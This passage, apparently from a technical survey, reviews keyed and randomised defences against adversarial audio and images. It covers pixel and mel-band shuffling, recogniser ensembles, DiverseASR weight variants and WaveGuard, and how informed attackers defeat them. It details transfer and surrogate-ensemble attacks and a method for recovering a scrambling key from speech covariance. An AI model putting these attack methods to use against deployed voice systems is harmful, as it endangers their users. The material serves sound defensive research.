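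Even without the weights, an attacker could do far more damage to pixel shuffling than AprilPyone and Kiya had found. Noise generated using an ordinary classifier lowered the defended model's accuracy by 36 points, and noise generated using an adversarially trained classifier lowered it by up to 76. Neither attack required any knowledge of the defence. The networks and attacks in the two papers differ, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but a 5% success rate for attacks made with the attacker's own key clearly did not show that transferred attacks in general would fail.

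LINAC followed the same pattern. Attacks made on any one surrogate with the attacker's own key left LINAC's accuracy at about 82%, the same as attacks made on the ordinary classifier. Even attacks made on ten such surrogates together did much less damage than attacks made on one classifier with adversarial training. This is probably because adversarial training makes a network much less sensitive to features peculiar to it, so noise that still works on it has to disturb features that other networks also use.

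Guessing LINAC's key did not help attackers much either. The best of 100,000 random keys gave 57% accuracy on clean pictures. However, LINAC adds about as much computation per picture as the large classifier itself uses. Rusu and colleagues do not claim that LINAC is robust.

The bypass attack needs the trained weights, so it does not affect a company that keeps both weights and key on its own server. The threat model of Taran and colleagues excludes the attack for that reason. For a keyed model on a phone or a smart speaker, though, hiding the key in secure hardware is not enough if customers can extract the weights.

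Query access can be just as useful to an attacker. Carlini (2023), in *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, broke a defence that combined a secret pattern over the image with a secret reordering of the class labels. He recovered both secrets using a public version of the model and the protected system's scores for images he chose. This reduced the defence's robustness from a claimed 98% to 8%. GPT-4 wrote all of the attack code under his direction.

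### Keyed versions of public models

More recent defences start from a public model, as most owners of private speech recognisers do. In *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings*, MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya (2023) used ConvMixer, a network whose first layer converts each 7 × 7 pixel patch of an ImageNet photograph into a vector. They retrained only this layer and the final classification layer, for one pass through the shuffled data. This took little computation, but clean accuracy fell from 80.2% to 72.0%.

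The attacker knows the method and has the public weights, but not the key or the retrained layers. When the attacker computed noise of 4/255 on the public model, the defended network's accuracy was 64.7%. When the attacker instead used a copy fine-tuned under a guessed key, accuracy was 70.6%, almost as high as without an attack, so imitating the defence with a single copy was less effective than ignoring it. An attack that combined the gradients of five keyed copies succeeded on 14.8% of the photographs that the defended network had labelled correctly, compared with 8.5% for one copy. Several copies may therefore do at least as much damage as the public model, whose noise reduced the number of correct labels by about a tenth, although the two tests used different measures.

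The shuffled blocks matched the patches exactly, so the first layer could have undone the key, by the weight-cancellation argument. The protection therefore probably arose because the first layer had only partly recovered after one pass through the data, which would also explain the lost accuracy. A control network with scrambled first-layer weights and no key would have tested this, but MaungMaung and colleagues did not report one.

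*A Random Ensemble of Encrypted Vision Transformers for Adversarially Robust Defense* describes a similar approach for vision transformers, which also divide images into patches. In this 2024 paper, a transformer fine-tuned on shuffled CIFAR-10 images had a clean accuracy of 97.7%, compared with 99.0% without a key. Accuracy stayed at or above 93.8% under gradient attacks made without the right key, but fell to 0.4% under Square Attack, which uses only the model's outputs in response to queries.

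Averaging the outputs of four transformers with different keys did not help, as Square Attack still reduced accuracy to 1.5%. When the system instead averaged three or four of them, chosen at random for each query, accuracy under the attack was 76.5%. The random choice makes the scores fluctuate, so the attacker cannot easily tell whether a small change to the picture helped. But there are only five possible combinations of three or four transformers. An attacker could remove most of the fluctuation by sending each picture several times and averaging the scores, and the paper reports no test of this.

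Keys still have an advantage over public transformations. An attacker can run a public transformation on any computer, but with a key they need the weights, access to the target or a good surrogate. *DRIFT* (2025) reports tests in which accuracy with JPEG compression or a series of random image transformations fell close to zero once the attacker took the transformation into account.

### What carries over to speech

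The loss of accuracy from shuffling depends on the network as much as on the data. The CIFAR-10 networks lost accuracy with larger blocks because their filters detect patterns among neighbouring pixels. Neighbouring mel bands are also related, so a recogniser whose filters slide along frequency would probably lose accuracy in a similar way. Whisper's first layer receives all the bands at once, so a Whisper model trained from scratch on reordered bands should lose no accuracy, but it should gain no protection. High clean accuracy under a key therefore does not necessarily mean that the key protects the model.

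The image experiment closest to fine-tuning Whisper on scrambled features is the one with patches. Attack transfer might fall at first only because the model has not finished adapting, so an experiment should measure transfer and clean accuracy at several points during training. Lost accuracy may be harder to recover in speech, because the image researchers had at least 50,000 labelled photographs, while a company working in a less common language may have 30 hours of recordings. A strong decoder could also mask part of the loss by predicting common words from context, while still getting names and numbers wrong.

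Success rates for images do not translate directly into word error rates, because a classifier gives one label per picture while a speech recogniser makes a long series of connected decisions. Suppose transferred noise changes each word with a probability of 5%, independently of the others. A 20-word sentence is then transcribed intact with probability $0.95^{20} \approx 36\%$, so almost two thirds of such sentences contain an error, although the noise adds only about 5 percentage points to the word error rate. A single wrong word may change the meaning of a voice command or a medical dictation.

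The choice of surrogate probably matters for speech as well. In the image experiments that compared surrogates, attacks made with a single surrogate under the attacker's own key were no more effective than attacks made with an ordinary classifier. Using several keyed surrogates together worked better, but against LINAC even ten were much less effective than one adversarially trained classifier without a key. A speech researcher who tests a keyed recogniser only against other keyed recognisers could therefore greatly overestimate its security. The bypass attack is not specific to images either. An attacker with a stolen recogniser and some transcribed speech could try to learn a replacement for a secret order of 80 mel bands, which is simpler than many of the transformations in the image experiments.

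## Experiments with secret keys in speech systems

Speech researchers have rarely tested a secret key against adversarial audio. The closest experiments vary recognisers in other ways, such as their whole design, some of their weights or the frequencies they use. Speech privacy research scrambles the input with a secret key, but its experiments measure how well an eavesdropper can transcribe the result.

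### Comparing several recognisers

In *A Multiversion Programming Inspired Approach to Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples*, Zeng, Su and colleagues (2018) sent each recording to several recognisers and flagged it if the transcripts differed too much. They used no key and relied on existing differences between the recognisers. The idea comes from multiversion programming, a 1977 method used in flight control software, in which several teams write the same program independently. The programs are unlikely to share a flaw, so if their outputs disagree, something has probably gone wrong.

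The experiments compared version 0.1.0 of Mozilla's DeepSpeech, the recogniser to be protected, with version 0.1.1, Google Cloud Speech and Amazon Transcribe. In one example, the speaker says "I wish you wouldn't" and the attacker wants the recogniser to write "a sight for sore eyes". DeepSpeech 0.1.0 writes the attacker's phrase, while Google and Amazon write the correct one. DeepSpeech 0.1.1 writes "I wish you live", so the targeted attack fails, but one of the four words is still wrong. A key with the same effect would block the attacker's phrase without restoring the correct transcript.

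The detector first converts each transcript into a code for its pronunciation, so that different spellings of similar sounds do not count as disagreement. It then compares the protected recogniser's transcript with each of the others, scores each pair's similarity from 0 to 1, and passes the scores to a small classifier. With one of the simpler similarity measures, a detector that used Google and Amazon wrongly flagged 7.9% of ordinary recordings without the conversion and less than 1% with it.

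Zeng and colleagues tested the detector on 2,400 ordinary recordings of read sentences and 2,400 adversarial ones. Attacks with full access to DeepSpeech 0.1.0 produced 1,800 of the adversarial recordings, taking about 18 minutes each. The other 600 came from a method that needs no access to the model's weights, takes about 90 minutes per recording and can insert only two words. The table shows the results as percentages.

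| Recognisers compared with DeepSpeech 0.1.0 | Accuracy | Ordinary recordings flagged | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech 0.1.1 | 99.56 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Google | 98.92 | 1.71 | 0.46 |
| Amazon | 99.71 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| All three | 99.88 | 0.04 | 0.21 |

The first row is the most relevant to secret keys. The two DeepSpeech versions have the same architecture, and the newer one only improves the implementation somewhat. Yet comparing them exposed 99.5% of the attacks, so the attacker's sentence almost never carried over from one version to the other. A keyed DeepSpeech would probably have resisted nearly all of these attacks even if the key had no effect.

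Zeng and colleagues made an even smaller change to Kaldi, another open-source recogniser, by raising one setting, the frame-subsampling factor, from 1 to 3. Recordings from CommanderSong, an attack that hides commands in music, had fooled the original Kaldi but did not fool the changed version. The setting was public, so an attacker who knew about it could have computed the attack on the changed version.

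They also tried to make attacks that fool two recognisers. They computed noise for the first recogniser, then used the altered recording as the starting point for an attack on the second. With Kaldi first and DeepSpeech second, the finished recordings fooled only DeepSpeech. With the two DeepSpeech versions, none of the recordings transferred. This procedure does nothing to preserve the first attack while the second is computed. Olivier and colleagues later optimised noise against two pretrained models at the same time, and their targeted attacks transferred.

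### How far the detector's results reach

The detector worked well on unseen attack methods. Zeng and colleagues used only ordinary recordings to set a similarity threshold that allowed up to 5% false alarms. With a single comparison recogniser, the detector caught at least 99.8% of the attacks. This makes sense because it relies on disagreement between recognisers rather than traces of a particular kind of noise.

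The false alarm rate is less certain. With all three comparison recognisers, 0.04% is one recording in 2,400, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.2%. The recordings were also clean audiobook readings, and recognisers are likely to disagree more about mumbled commands in a noisy kitchen. Half of the test recordings were attacks, whereas attacks on a real voice assistant would be rare. If one recording in 100,000 is an attack, a false alarm rate of 0.04% produces about 40 false alarms for every real attack.

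The comparison recognisers also have to be accurate. The detector's accuracy fell below 80% when it used Kaldi, which made more mistakes on ordinary speech. An ensemble of keyed recognisers would have the same problem if the keys lowered their accuracy, because the recognisers would then disagree about recordings that nobody had attacked.

Zeng and colleagues expected that attackers would eventually find transferable attacks, so they trained their detector to catch them without having any examples. If a future attack fooled DeepSpeech and Google but not Amazon, DeepSpeech and Google would both output the attacker's sentence. The similarity score between them would be as high as for ordinary speech, while the score between DeepSpeech and Amazon would stay low. They could therefore create training examples by combining scores from ordinary recordings with scores from existing attacks. A detector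 trained this way should keep working as long as at least one recogniser is not fooled.

AudioShield, the system that protects callers from eavesdroppers, has since made both Google's and Amazon's services get most characters wrong in more than three quarters of recordings. Comparing transcripts from different recognisers might still flag such recordings, because recognisers that fail in different ways produce different text, but it could not recover what the speaker said. An attacker who only wants to make a voice assistant unusable would therefore succeed whether the assistant acted on the wrong text or rejected the recording.

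An attacker who wants a particular command can start from a sentence that already resembles it. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge this limit but also regard it as a strength, because the attacker has far fewer sentences to choose from. For a smart lock, "lock the door" and "unlock the door" are similar sentences with opposite effects.

### Changing selected weights

Running four recognisers for every command is expensive, and two of the four in this experiment belong to other companies. Ying Meng and Zeng later developed a way to produce many versions of a single recogniser and published it in June 2026 as *Diversified Neural Networks*. The public review in MobiSys' *Accepted Papers* calls the system DiverseASR, while the Polish press report *Bot może usłyszeć polecenie, którego ty nie słyszysz. Konieczna nowa ochrona* (Spider's Web, 2026) calls it DivNet.

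The variants differ in some of their weights and receive the same acoustic input. According to the MobiSys review, Meng and Zeng look for weights that matter a lot for adversarial recordings but little for ordinary speech. They work out how much each of these weights can safely change, then generate variants by changing the weights within those limits.

The linear approximation used earlier for changes to the audio also shows why such weights could exist. Let $x'$ be an adversarial recording with the attacker's text $t$, and let $x$ be an ordinary recording with the correct transcript $y$. If weight $w_i$ changes by a small amount $d$, the two losses change by approximately

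$$d\,\frac{\partial \ell(x', t)}{\partial w_i} \qquad \text{and} \qquad d\,\frac{\partial \ell(x, y)}{\partial w_i}.$$

A suitable weight has a large derivative for the loss on the attacker's text and a small one for the loss on the correct transcript. Suppose these derivatives are 40 and 1. Changing the weight by $d = 0.01$ then raises the first loss by 0.4 and the second by 0.01. In a CTC recogniser the loss is the negative logarithm of the text's probability, so ten such changes multiply the probability of the attacker's text by $e^{-4} \approx 0.02$ and that of the correct transcript by $e^{-0.1} \approx 0.90$. The recogniser then probably stops outputting the attacker's text but still transcribes ordinary speech correctly.

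The same calculation suggests that an attacker could respond by continuing the attack after the recogniser first outputs the chosen text. Many attacks stop at that point, when the chosen text is only slightly more probable than the next most probable text. Continuing can make the margin much larger if the attacker allows louder noise. If the chosen text starts out $e^{6}$ times as probable as any other, its probability can fall by a factor of $e^{4}$ and the recogniser will still output it, provided that the other texts do not become more probable.

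Meng and Zeng change the weights after training, so no later training step can cancel the change, whereas training can cancel the scrambling of features. The argument that a key can do no better than a new training seed therefore does not apply. However, the variants share most of their weights, and Nafez and colleagues found that even 1,000 hours of fine-tuning hardly reduced the damage from attacks computed on the original model. Variants can only be safe from each other's attacks if a careful choice of weights reduces this damage much more than general fine-tuning did.

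### What Meng and Zeng tested

Meng and Zeng tested the system on wav2vec 2.0 and DeepSpeech against digital and physical attacks. According to the MobiSys review, they included strong attackers who knew about the defence, tried to make transferable recordings, used louder noise and generated their own variants. The reviewers judged the defence effective and better than existing ones, with a "false detection" rate below 0.03% and no extra computation during recognition.

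The review gives no transfer rates or word error rates, and it does not define false detection. The term usually means that a detector flags an ordinary recording by mistake. If so, the 0.03% reflects the inconvenience to ordinary users, not how often an attack computed on one variant works on another. The review's claim that the variants preserve recognition accuracy is also hard to assess without a figure. If a recogniser's word error rate is 5%, an increase of half a percentage point could be described as preserving accuracy even though it means 10% more errors.

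Two comparisons would show how much of the protection comes from the choice of weights. One would change the same number of randomly chosen weights by similar amounts, since the older attacks on DeepSpeech failed after almost any change. The other would measure untargeted attacks by WER, because a variant that does not output the attacker's sentence may still transcribe the audio wrongly, for example as "I wish you live".

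Zeng writes of "trillions of orthogonal variants", and Spider's Web reports that the possible combinations outnumber the atoms in the observable universe. ("Orthogonal" here apparently means that an attack on one variant does not work on another, and is unrelated to the orthogonal matrices that rotate features.) Such numbers are easy to reach. If each selected weight can take one of two values, 40 weights give about a trillion variants and 266 give about $10^{80}$, a common estimate for the number of atoms. Most of these variants would differ from some other variant in only a single weight, and an attack would almost certainly transfer between those two. A manufacturer therefore needs a set of variants that are all far enough apart, and the number available is much smaller.

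The descriptions of the system do not mention a secret key. A manufacturer could add one by using a secret seed to choose the changes, but would then have to keep both the seed and the finished weights secret. This would be similar to giving each device its own key, which protects other people's speakers only if attacks do not transfer between variants.

Producing a new variant is much faster than retraining a recogniser on newly scrambled features. Spider's Web reports that each variant takes only a few milliseconds after the initial analysis. A manufacturer could therefore install a different variant on every device. A company that suspected a leak could change variants the same day, which largely solves the problem of replacing a compromised key.

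An attacker with the original model and the published method could also generate 1,000 variants in a few seconds and look for noise that works on many of them. To do the same against a recogniser with scrambled features, the attacker would have to train a surrogate for each key. Computing gradients on 1,000 variants still takes 1,000 times as long as on one, but the attacker needs to do it only once to make a recording that might work on many devices.

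### Different frequencies for different models

Keyword spotting is the task of detecting a wake word such as "Alexa". In *Towards More Robust Keyword Spotting for Voice Assistants*, Ahmed, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) proposed a system called EKOS that comes closer to changing the features. It combines several models, each trained on different harmonics, the multiples of a voice's basic pitch. Speech is redundant across these frequencies, so each model can recognise the wake word from its own harmonics. An attacker who wants to trigger the assistant has to alter more of the spectrum than with a single model.

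This protection does not need a secret. An attacker who knows which frequencies each model uses still has to fool enough of the models, and the additional noise is likely to be more audible. Keeping the division of the spectrum secret could make the attack even harder, but only if attacks did not already transfer between models that use different frequencies.

The researchers also played sound over the air to ordinary devices and commercial voice assistants. When there was no attack, EKOS improved precision, the proportion of activations that follow a real wake word. That is useful for people whose conversations a smart speaker might otherwise record by accident, but it does not measure transfer. Keyword spotting is also a single yes-or-no decision, so success at it would not show that a recogniser could transcribe whole sentences correctly from part of the spectrum.

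### Scrambled speech and the wrong key

Kiya, Shiota and their colleagues, who also developed several of the keyed image defences, designed their speech scrambling for privacy. None of the speech experiments described here involved adversarial noise.

One of their results could easily be mistaken for evidence of a defence. Niwa and colleagues flipped the signs of values in a log-mel spectrogram under a secret key, and a recogniser set up for that key had a WER of 4.4% with the right key and 98.3% with a wrong one. With $T_k$ and $\phi$ as before, and $f_k$ for the recogniser set up for key $k$, the second figure measures the output of

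$$f_k(T_{k'}\,\phi(x)),$$

where $k'$ is the wrong key. Someone who attacks a keyed recogniser with noise $\delta$ is in a different position, because the server always applies the right key. The recogniser then computes

$$f_k(T_k\,\phi(x + \delta)).$$

The first layer cancels the key exactly, so every attack computed on the original recogniser also works on the keyed one. A system can therefore be useless to someone with the wrong key yet offer no protection against adversarial audio.

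A low WER with the wrong key is also a poor guide to how well a transformation resists transferred attacks. When Niwa and colleagues shuffled small patches, the WER was only 14.2%, a serious weakness for privacy because an eavesdropper can read most of the words. But the shuffling and the sign flips cancel equally well when the server uses the right key, so they are equally ineffective against transferred attacks.

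### Accuracy under random keys

The eavesdropping experiment by Tanaka and colleagues, which scrambled blocks of ten audio samples with random orthogonal matrices, also gives a rough idea of how much accuracy a recogniser might lose under a keyed defence. The recogniser they fine-tuned under a new key for every utterance had a WER 1.9 percentage points higher than on unscrambled speech. A defender's recogniser would have to learn only one key, which is easier, so with enough training it should do at least as well. This suggests a loss of no more than about two percentage points for this kind of scrambling. Standard adversarial training reduced accuracy by more, 3.9 points, in the experiments of Nafez and colleagues, although the recognisers, languages and recordings were different.

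The result also qualifies the argument that a network trained for every possible transformation can perform well only on average, because its average performance was quite good.

### Recovering the key

An eavesdropper who has both the original and the scrambled version of a short passage can calculate the key directly. If the columns of $X$ are ten original blocks and the columns of $Y$ are the same blocks after scrambling, then $Y = QX$, where $Q$ is the secret matrix. As long as no original block is a combination of the others,

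$$Q = YX^{-1}.$$

Ten blocks contain 100 samples, or about six milliseconds of sound at 16,000 samples per second. The harder version that Tanaka and colleagues tested uses nine matrices in turn, so the eavesdropper would need at least 900 samples, or about 56 milliseconds. In practice the eavesdropper would use a longer passage to average out rounding errors, but a single known word should be enough.

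Even without an original, an eavesdropper can learn a good deal about the key from the scrambled speech. Neighbouring audio samples usually have similar values, so blocks of speech vary much more in some directions than in others. Blocks of two samples, for example, vary mostly along (1, 1), where both samples rise and fall together. The rotation with entries 0.6 and 0.8 from the earlier example moves this direction to (−0.2, 1.4). An eavesdropper who sees that the scrambled blocks vary mostly along (−0.2, 1.4) can work out the rotation, apart from some uncertainty about signs.

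For blocks of ten samples, let $C$ be the covariance matrix of ordinary speech, which records how strongly each pair of positions in a block varies together. The covariance matrix of the scrambled speech is

$$C' = Q\,C\,Q^\top.$$

$C$ and $C'$ have the same eigenvalues, and $Q$ turns the eigenvectors of $C$ (the directions of greatest to least variation) into those of $C'$. If the eigenvalues are all different, the eavesdropper can match the eigenvectors by the size of their eigenvalues. Each eigenvector can point either way, which leaves $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ candidates for $Q$, few enough to try them all. The estimate is only approximate, because any one utterance differs from average speech and some eigenvalues may be close together. But a ten-second utterance contains 16,000 blocks, so even with nine matrices, each one scrambles almost 1,800 blocks.

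Both calculations require access to the scrambled audio. An attacker who uploads recordings to a keyed recogniser and receives only text never gets that audio, so the calculations do not break a defence that does all its scrambling on a server. They would matter if a smart speaker scrambled the audio and sent it over a network that an attacker could observe. The defender would then also have to protect the connection with ordinary encryption.

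An attacker outside the server could still use the recogniser that Tanaka and colleagues fine-tuned as a surrogate, because it works under almost any key and was trained without knowledge of the secret one. The attacker would not have to train a separate model for every guessed key. Noise that fools this recogniser under many random keys might also fool one with a secret key, but how often is unknown.

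## Adaptive attacks by those who know the method but not the key

An attacker who knows everything about a keyed recogniser except its key can build imitations of it, by drawing new keys from the same generator and following the same training procedure. The attacker then looks for noise that works under nearly every key, because such noise should also work under the secret one. They can train a separate surrogate for each of several keys and attack them all together, or they can use one recogniser that tolerates many transformations and average the attack over those. (An attacker who has stolen the trained weights needs neither, because the parametric bypass approximation of Rusu and colleagues learns a stand-in for the secret transformation.)

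### Attacking several surrogates together

A joint attack adds up the surrogates' gradients at every step of PGD. How much this helps depends on what the gradients have in common. Suppose that the gradients of the target and of all $n$ surrogates have length 1, and that any two of them have the same cosine, $c$. The sum of the surrogates' gradients then has a dot product of $nc$ with the target's gradient, and its squared length is $n + n(n-1)c$. The share of the white-box effect that transfers is therefore

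$$\cos\theta = \frac{nc}{\sqrt{n + n(n-1)c}}.$$

If $c = 0.1$, an attack on one surrogate keeps 10% of its effect on the target, an attack on ten keeps 23%, and an attack on a hundred keeps 30%. As the number of surrogates grows, the figure approaches $\sqrt{c}$, about 32%. Adding surrogates helps because the key-specific parts of the gradients average out, while the part that all keys share accumulates. If $c = 0$, there is no shared part and extra surrogates do not help.

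This agrees with the image experiments, where a single surrogate under the attacker's own key worked poorly and several together worked better. *A Random Ensemble of Encrypted models for Enhancing Robustness against Adversarial Examples* cites evidence that pixel shuffling under different keys reduces transfer between image models with the same architecture, which corresponds to a small $c$. Even with a small $c$, though, the attacker can still gain by combining surrogates.

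If a recogniser's first layer can cancel the key, as in a Whisper model trained from scratch on permuted bands, surrogates with different keys are equivalent to ordinary surrogates with different seeds, so the attacker can train surrogates without keys. Attacks made with even one surrogate may be very effective, as the TransferBreaker experiments showed for recognisers without a key.

An attacker may also obtain part of the secret. *A Random Ensemble of Encrypted Vision Transformers for Adversarially Robust Defense* reports that a random ensemble of four keyed image models stayed accurate under attack when the attacker knew one of the four keys. A system with a single key has no other secret keys to rely on if that key leaks.

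### Averaging over random transformations

*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) presented expectation over transformation, a method for making physical objects that fool image classifiers. A change computed for one photograph often stops working when the camera moves, so the researchers optimised the change for many random viewpoints at once. They 3D-printed a turtle that a classifier labelled as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs.

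For an untargeted attack on speech, the same method looks for the noise $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim \mathcal{T}}\left[\ell\left(f(t(x+\delta)),\, y\right)\right],$$

where $f$ is the recogniser and $t$ is a transformation drawn at random from the distribution $\mathcal{T}$. The attacker cannot compute this average exactly. At each step they draw $R$ transformations and follow the mean of the gradients,

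$$\frac{1}{R}\sum_{i=1}^{R} \nabla_\delta\, \ell\left(f(t_i(x+\delta)),\, y\right).$$

The same recogniser $f$ appears in every term. This suits an attack on a defence with fresh randomness, because that defence's network has to work under any transformation. A keyed network may transcribe almost nothing correctly under a wrong key, and its gradients are then of little use for fooling a recogniser that works. The 30-key attack of AprilPyone and Kiya, for instance, is a severe test only if each key is paired with a network that works under it. An attacker can avoid this problem by using a single surrogate that works under almost any key, like the recogniser that Tanaka and colleagues fine-tuned.

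### From sampled keys to the secret key

Suppose an attacker tests a finished recording on 20 keyed recognisers that were not used to compute it, and it fools 18 of them. If the secret key is another draw from the generator that produced the 20 test keys, the recording has roughly a 90% chance of working on the target. Twenty is a small sample, but if the true chance were below 72%, a result this good would occur less than 5% of the time.

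The number of possible keys does not affect this calculation. The $2^{395}$ possible orders of 80 mel bands do not make a sample of 20 keys less informative, just as an opinion poll of 1,000 people is about as accurate for a large country as for a small one.

The inference fails if the attacker tests the recording on the same surrogates used to compute it. If ten surrogates have perpendicular gradients, so that $c = 0$, a joint attack keeps $1/\sqrt{10}$, or 32%, of the white-box effect on each. That may be enough to fool all ten, but the recording has no effect on an eleventh. Athalye and colleagues avoided this mistake by drawing new transformations for their tests. They applied 1,000 random transformations to each of 1,000 altered images, and on average the classifier chose the attacker's label 96.4% of the time.

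The target may also differ from the test recognisers in more than its key, for example if the defender trained it on private recordings. A surrogate that works under every key has a related weakness. The attacker can test a recording on it under 1,000 new keys with little computation, but every test uses the surrogate's weights, which differ from the target's.

A defender could test many keys and keep an unusually resistant one, so that the secret key is not typical. An attacker who knows about this selection can choose their own keys in the same way. The defender's better hope is that no noise within the loudness limit works under most keys, so the attacker cannot fool even 18 recognisers out of 20. Athalye and colleagues observed that a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger change to the input. How much louder the noise must be for audio has to be measured by experiment,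 and most experiments have tested transformations that are public or freshly random.

### How loud an informed attack has to be

Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021) proposed *WaveGuard*, a detector that transcribes every recording before and after a transformation and raises an alarm if the transcripts differ too much. The transformation is not secret. They tried filtering, rounding the samples, lowering the sampling rate, and two methods that discard more of the sound. One reduces the audio to a mel spectrogram and reconstructs a waveform from it. The other, linear predictive coding, estimates how the speaker's vocal tract shapes the sound, then regenerates the speech by passing random noise through that estimate.

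The detector's accuracy was between 98.5% and 100% against targeted attacks on DeepSpeech that ignored it. Hussain and colleagues then attacked the detector too, by minimising the sum of two losses so that both transcripts would match the attacker's phrase. The table shows the average peak of the resulting noise, for samples that range up to 32,768. Half of the test recordings were attacks, so an accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing.

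| Transformation | Peak of the noise | Relative to the speech peak | Detector accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 81 | −45 dB | – |
| Filtering | 92 | −44 dB | 50% |
| Rounding | 215 | −37 dB | 50% |
| Lower sampling rate | 342 | −33 dB | 50% |
| Mel reconstruction | 500 | −29 dB | 95.5% |
| Mel reconstruction | 2,461 | −15 dB | 50% |
| Linear predictive coding | 500 | −29 dB | 86% |
| Linear predictive coding | 2,167 | −17 dB | 50% |

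Defeating the mel reconstruction required noise with a peak 30 times as high as that needed to fool DeepSpeech without a detector. The noise peaked at about 18% of the speech's peak, which is clearly audible. A public transformation can therefore make an informed attack much louder, so a keyed one should have to outperform it before anyone attributes the protection to the key.

The first informed attack on linear predictive coding computed gradients as if the transformation left the audio unchanged. The detector caught every recording, even when the noise peaked higher than the speech. Hussain and colleagues found the limit of 2,167 only after they programmed a version of the transformation with usable derivatives. A secret lookup table might pose the same difficulty, and a tester could easily mistake the effect of poor gradients for the effect of the key.

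They also gave the attacker the seed for the random noise in linear predictive coding. A defender could have kept that seed secret, but the experiment did not measure how much this would have helped.

In an appendix, Hussain and colleagues tested whether the detector, using its two stronger transformations, could catch attacks made against an undefended DeepSpeech. They scaled up the noise until it peaked at 8,000, more than three times the peak of the noise that had defeated the detector, and the detector was still 97% to 99% accurate. They contrast this with image research, where attacks on undefended models had transferred to defended ones. The detector had no key, so the entire gap between this attacker and the one who defeated it comes from knowledge of the method. A keyed recogniser could therefore pass the same test even if its key contributed nothing.

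### Noise that survives shuffled time

Random transformations can also strengthen an attack on recognisers that have no defence. In *Time Shuffle*, Deng, Ye and colleagues (2026) cut a recording into pieces, shuffle them randomly and compute the gradient for the result. At each step they add the gradients from three such shuffles, with a reduced weight, to the ordinary gradient.

Deng and colleagues chose shuffling because speech models tolerate it well. Across speech recognition, keyword spotting and speaker verification (checking whether a voice belongs to a particular person), models kept on average 83.7% of their original accuracy on time-shuffled input. Keyword spotters kept 92–98% of their accuracy when the whole recording was cut into three pieces and rearranged. For speech recognition, the researchers cut each phoneme (an individual sound of speech) into three pieces and shuffled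 only within it. The WER of wav2vec 2.0 still rose tenfold, from 2% to 20%, although by their measure it kept 81% of its performance. The WERs of two other recognisers rose from 2% to 24% and from 3% to 47%.

The table shows how attacks computed on one model in each task affected other models, with and without shuffling inside phonemes. For speech recognition the figures are WERs, and for keyword spotting they are the share of recordings the target misclassified.

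| Task and target | Standard attack | With shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, Conformer | 12.4% | 24.5% |
| Speech recognition, CRDNN | 15.8% | 26.3% |
| Keyword spotting, Wav2KWS | 43.0% | 56.1% |
| Keyword spotting, KWT | 50.3% | 58.6% |

Another attack outperformed shuffling on CRDNN, reaching 30.2%. When Deng and colleagues combined shuffling with an attack that randomly alters the spectrum, the combination did almost no damage to any speech recogniser.

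These results suggest that shuffling time under a secret key may be a weak defence. Shuffling moves short sound patterns but leaves most of them intact, so noise that acts on such patterns could still work when the order is secret. Three pieces have only six possible orders. An attacker could average over all six on a public keyword spotter, which already tolerates them, without training any keyed surrogates.

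The warning is weaker for speech recognition because moving whole seconds of speech is very different from shuffling within a phoneme, and a recogniser retrained for one secret order might learn to rely on other patterns. Deng and colleagues did not test a keyed model in any of the three tasks.

### Defences with fresh randomness

Other researchers put the random transformation in the defence. In *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022) tested 22 transformations against seven attacks. Speaker recognition identifies who is talking, not what is said, but it uses much the same acoustic features as speech recognition.

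Most of the 22 defences failed once the attacker took them into account. The most successful was feature compression, which the study itself proposed. It sorts the columns of acoustic features into groups of similar columns and replaces each group with its average. The grouping starts from randomly chosen columns, so the same recording produces slightly different features each time. Without further protection, white-box attacks defeated feature compression by averaging over this randomness or making larger changes to the audio.

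Combining it with adversarial training worked much better. In the first test, the attacker averaged 50 random draws at each of 100 PGD steps. The system identified 85.5% of speakers correctly, compared with 53.8% for adversarial training alone, a gain of almost 32 percentage points. Chen and colleagues then tuned the attack on a sample of 1,000 recordings. With 275 draws and smaller steps, accuracy fell to 60.62%, compared with 47.0% under the best attack on adversarial training alone. This gain of 13.62 points was less than half that in the first test. The number of gradient computations the attacker needed per recording rose from 100 to 27,500, which is inconvenient but feasible.

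Chen and colleagues attribute the improvement to the variety that random compression adds to the training data. If they are right, fixing the starting columns with a secret key would probably remove much of the benefit, because every recording would be compressed the same way.

Olivier and Raj (2021), in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, tested a speech recognition system that makes 16 copies of a recording, adds different random noise to each, transcribes them all and takes a vote on each word. They also fine-tuned DeepSpeech 2 on noisy speech to help it cope with the added noise. The attacker knew all this and averaged 16 gradients per step. The table gives WERs on 100 recordings, in per cent and capped at 100, for four strengths of adversarial noise.

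| System | Clean | 35 dB | 30 dB | 25 dB | 20 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DeepSpeech 2 | 8 | 63 | 89 | 100 | 100 |
| Fine-tuned on noisy speech | 13 | 46 | 63 | 83 | 100 |
| Random noise also added before recognition | 19 | 35 | 46 | 64 | 77 |
| Sixteen noisy copies and a vote | 14 | 34 | 46 | 60 | 77 |

Training on noisy speech and adding noise before recognition both help. The vote mainly recovers accuracy on clean speech. Under untargeted attacks at 25 dB, the complete system still gets more than half of the words wrong.

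Targeted attacks became much more noticeable. To make the complete system transcribe a chosen sentence, the attacker needed about 80 times as much noise power as for the ordinary recogniser (a signal-to-noise ratio of about 8 dB, compared with 27 dB).

Olivier and Raj also ran the untargeted attack without averaging. This lowered the WERs by 5 to 7 points between 25 and 35 dB, so testing only with an attack that ignored the randomness would have made the defence look somewhat better than it was.

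### Whether randomness helps the defender

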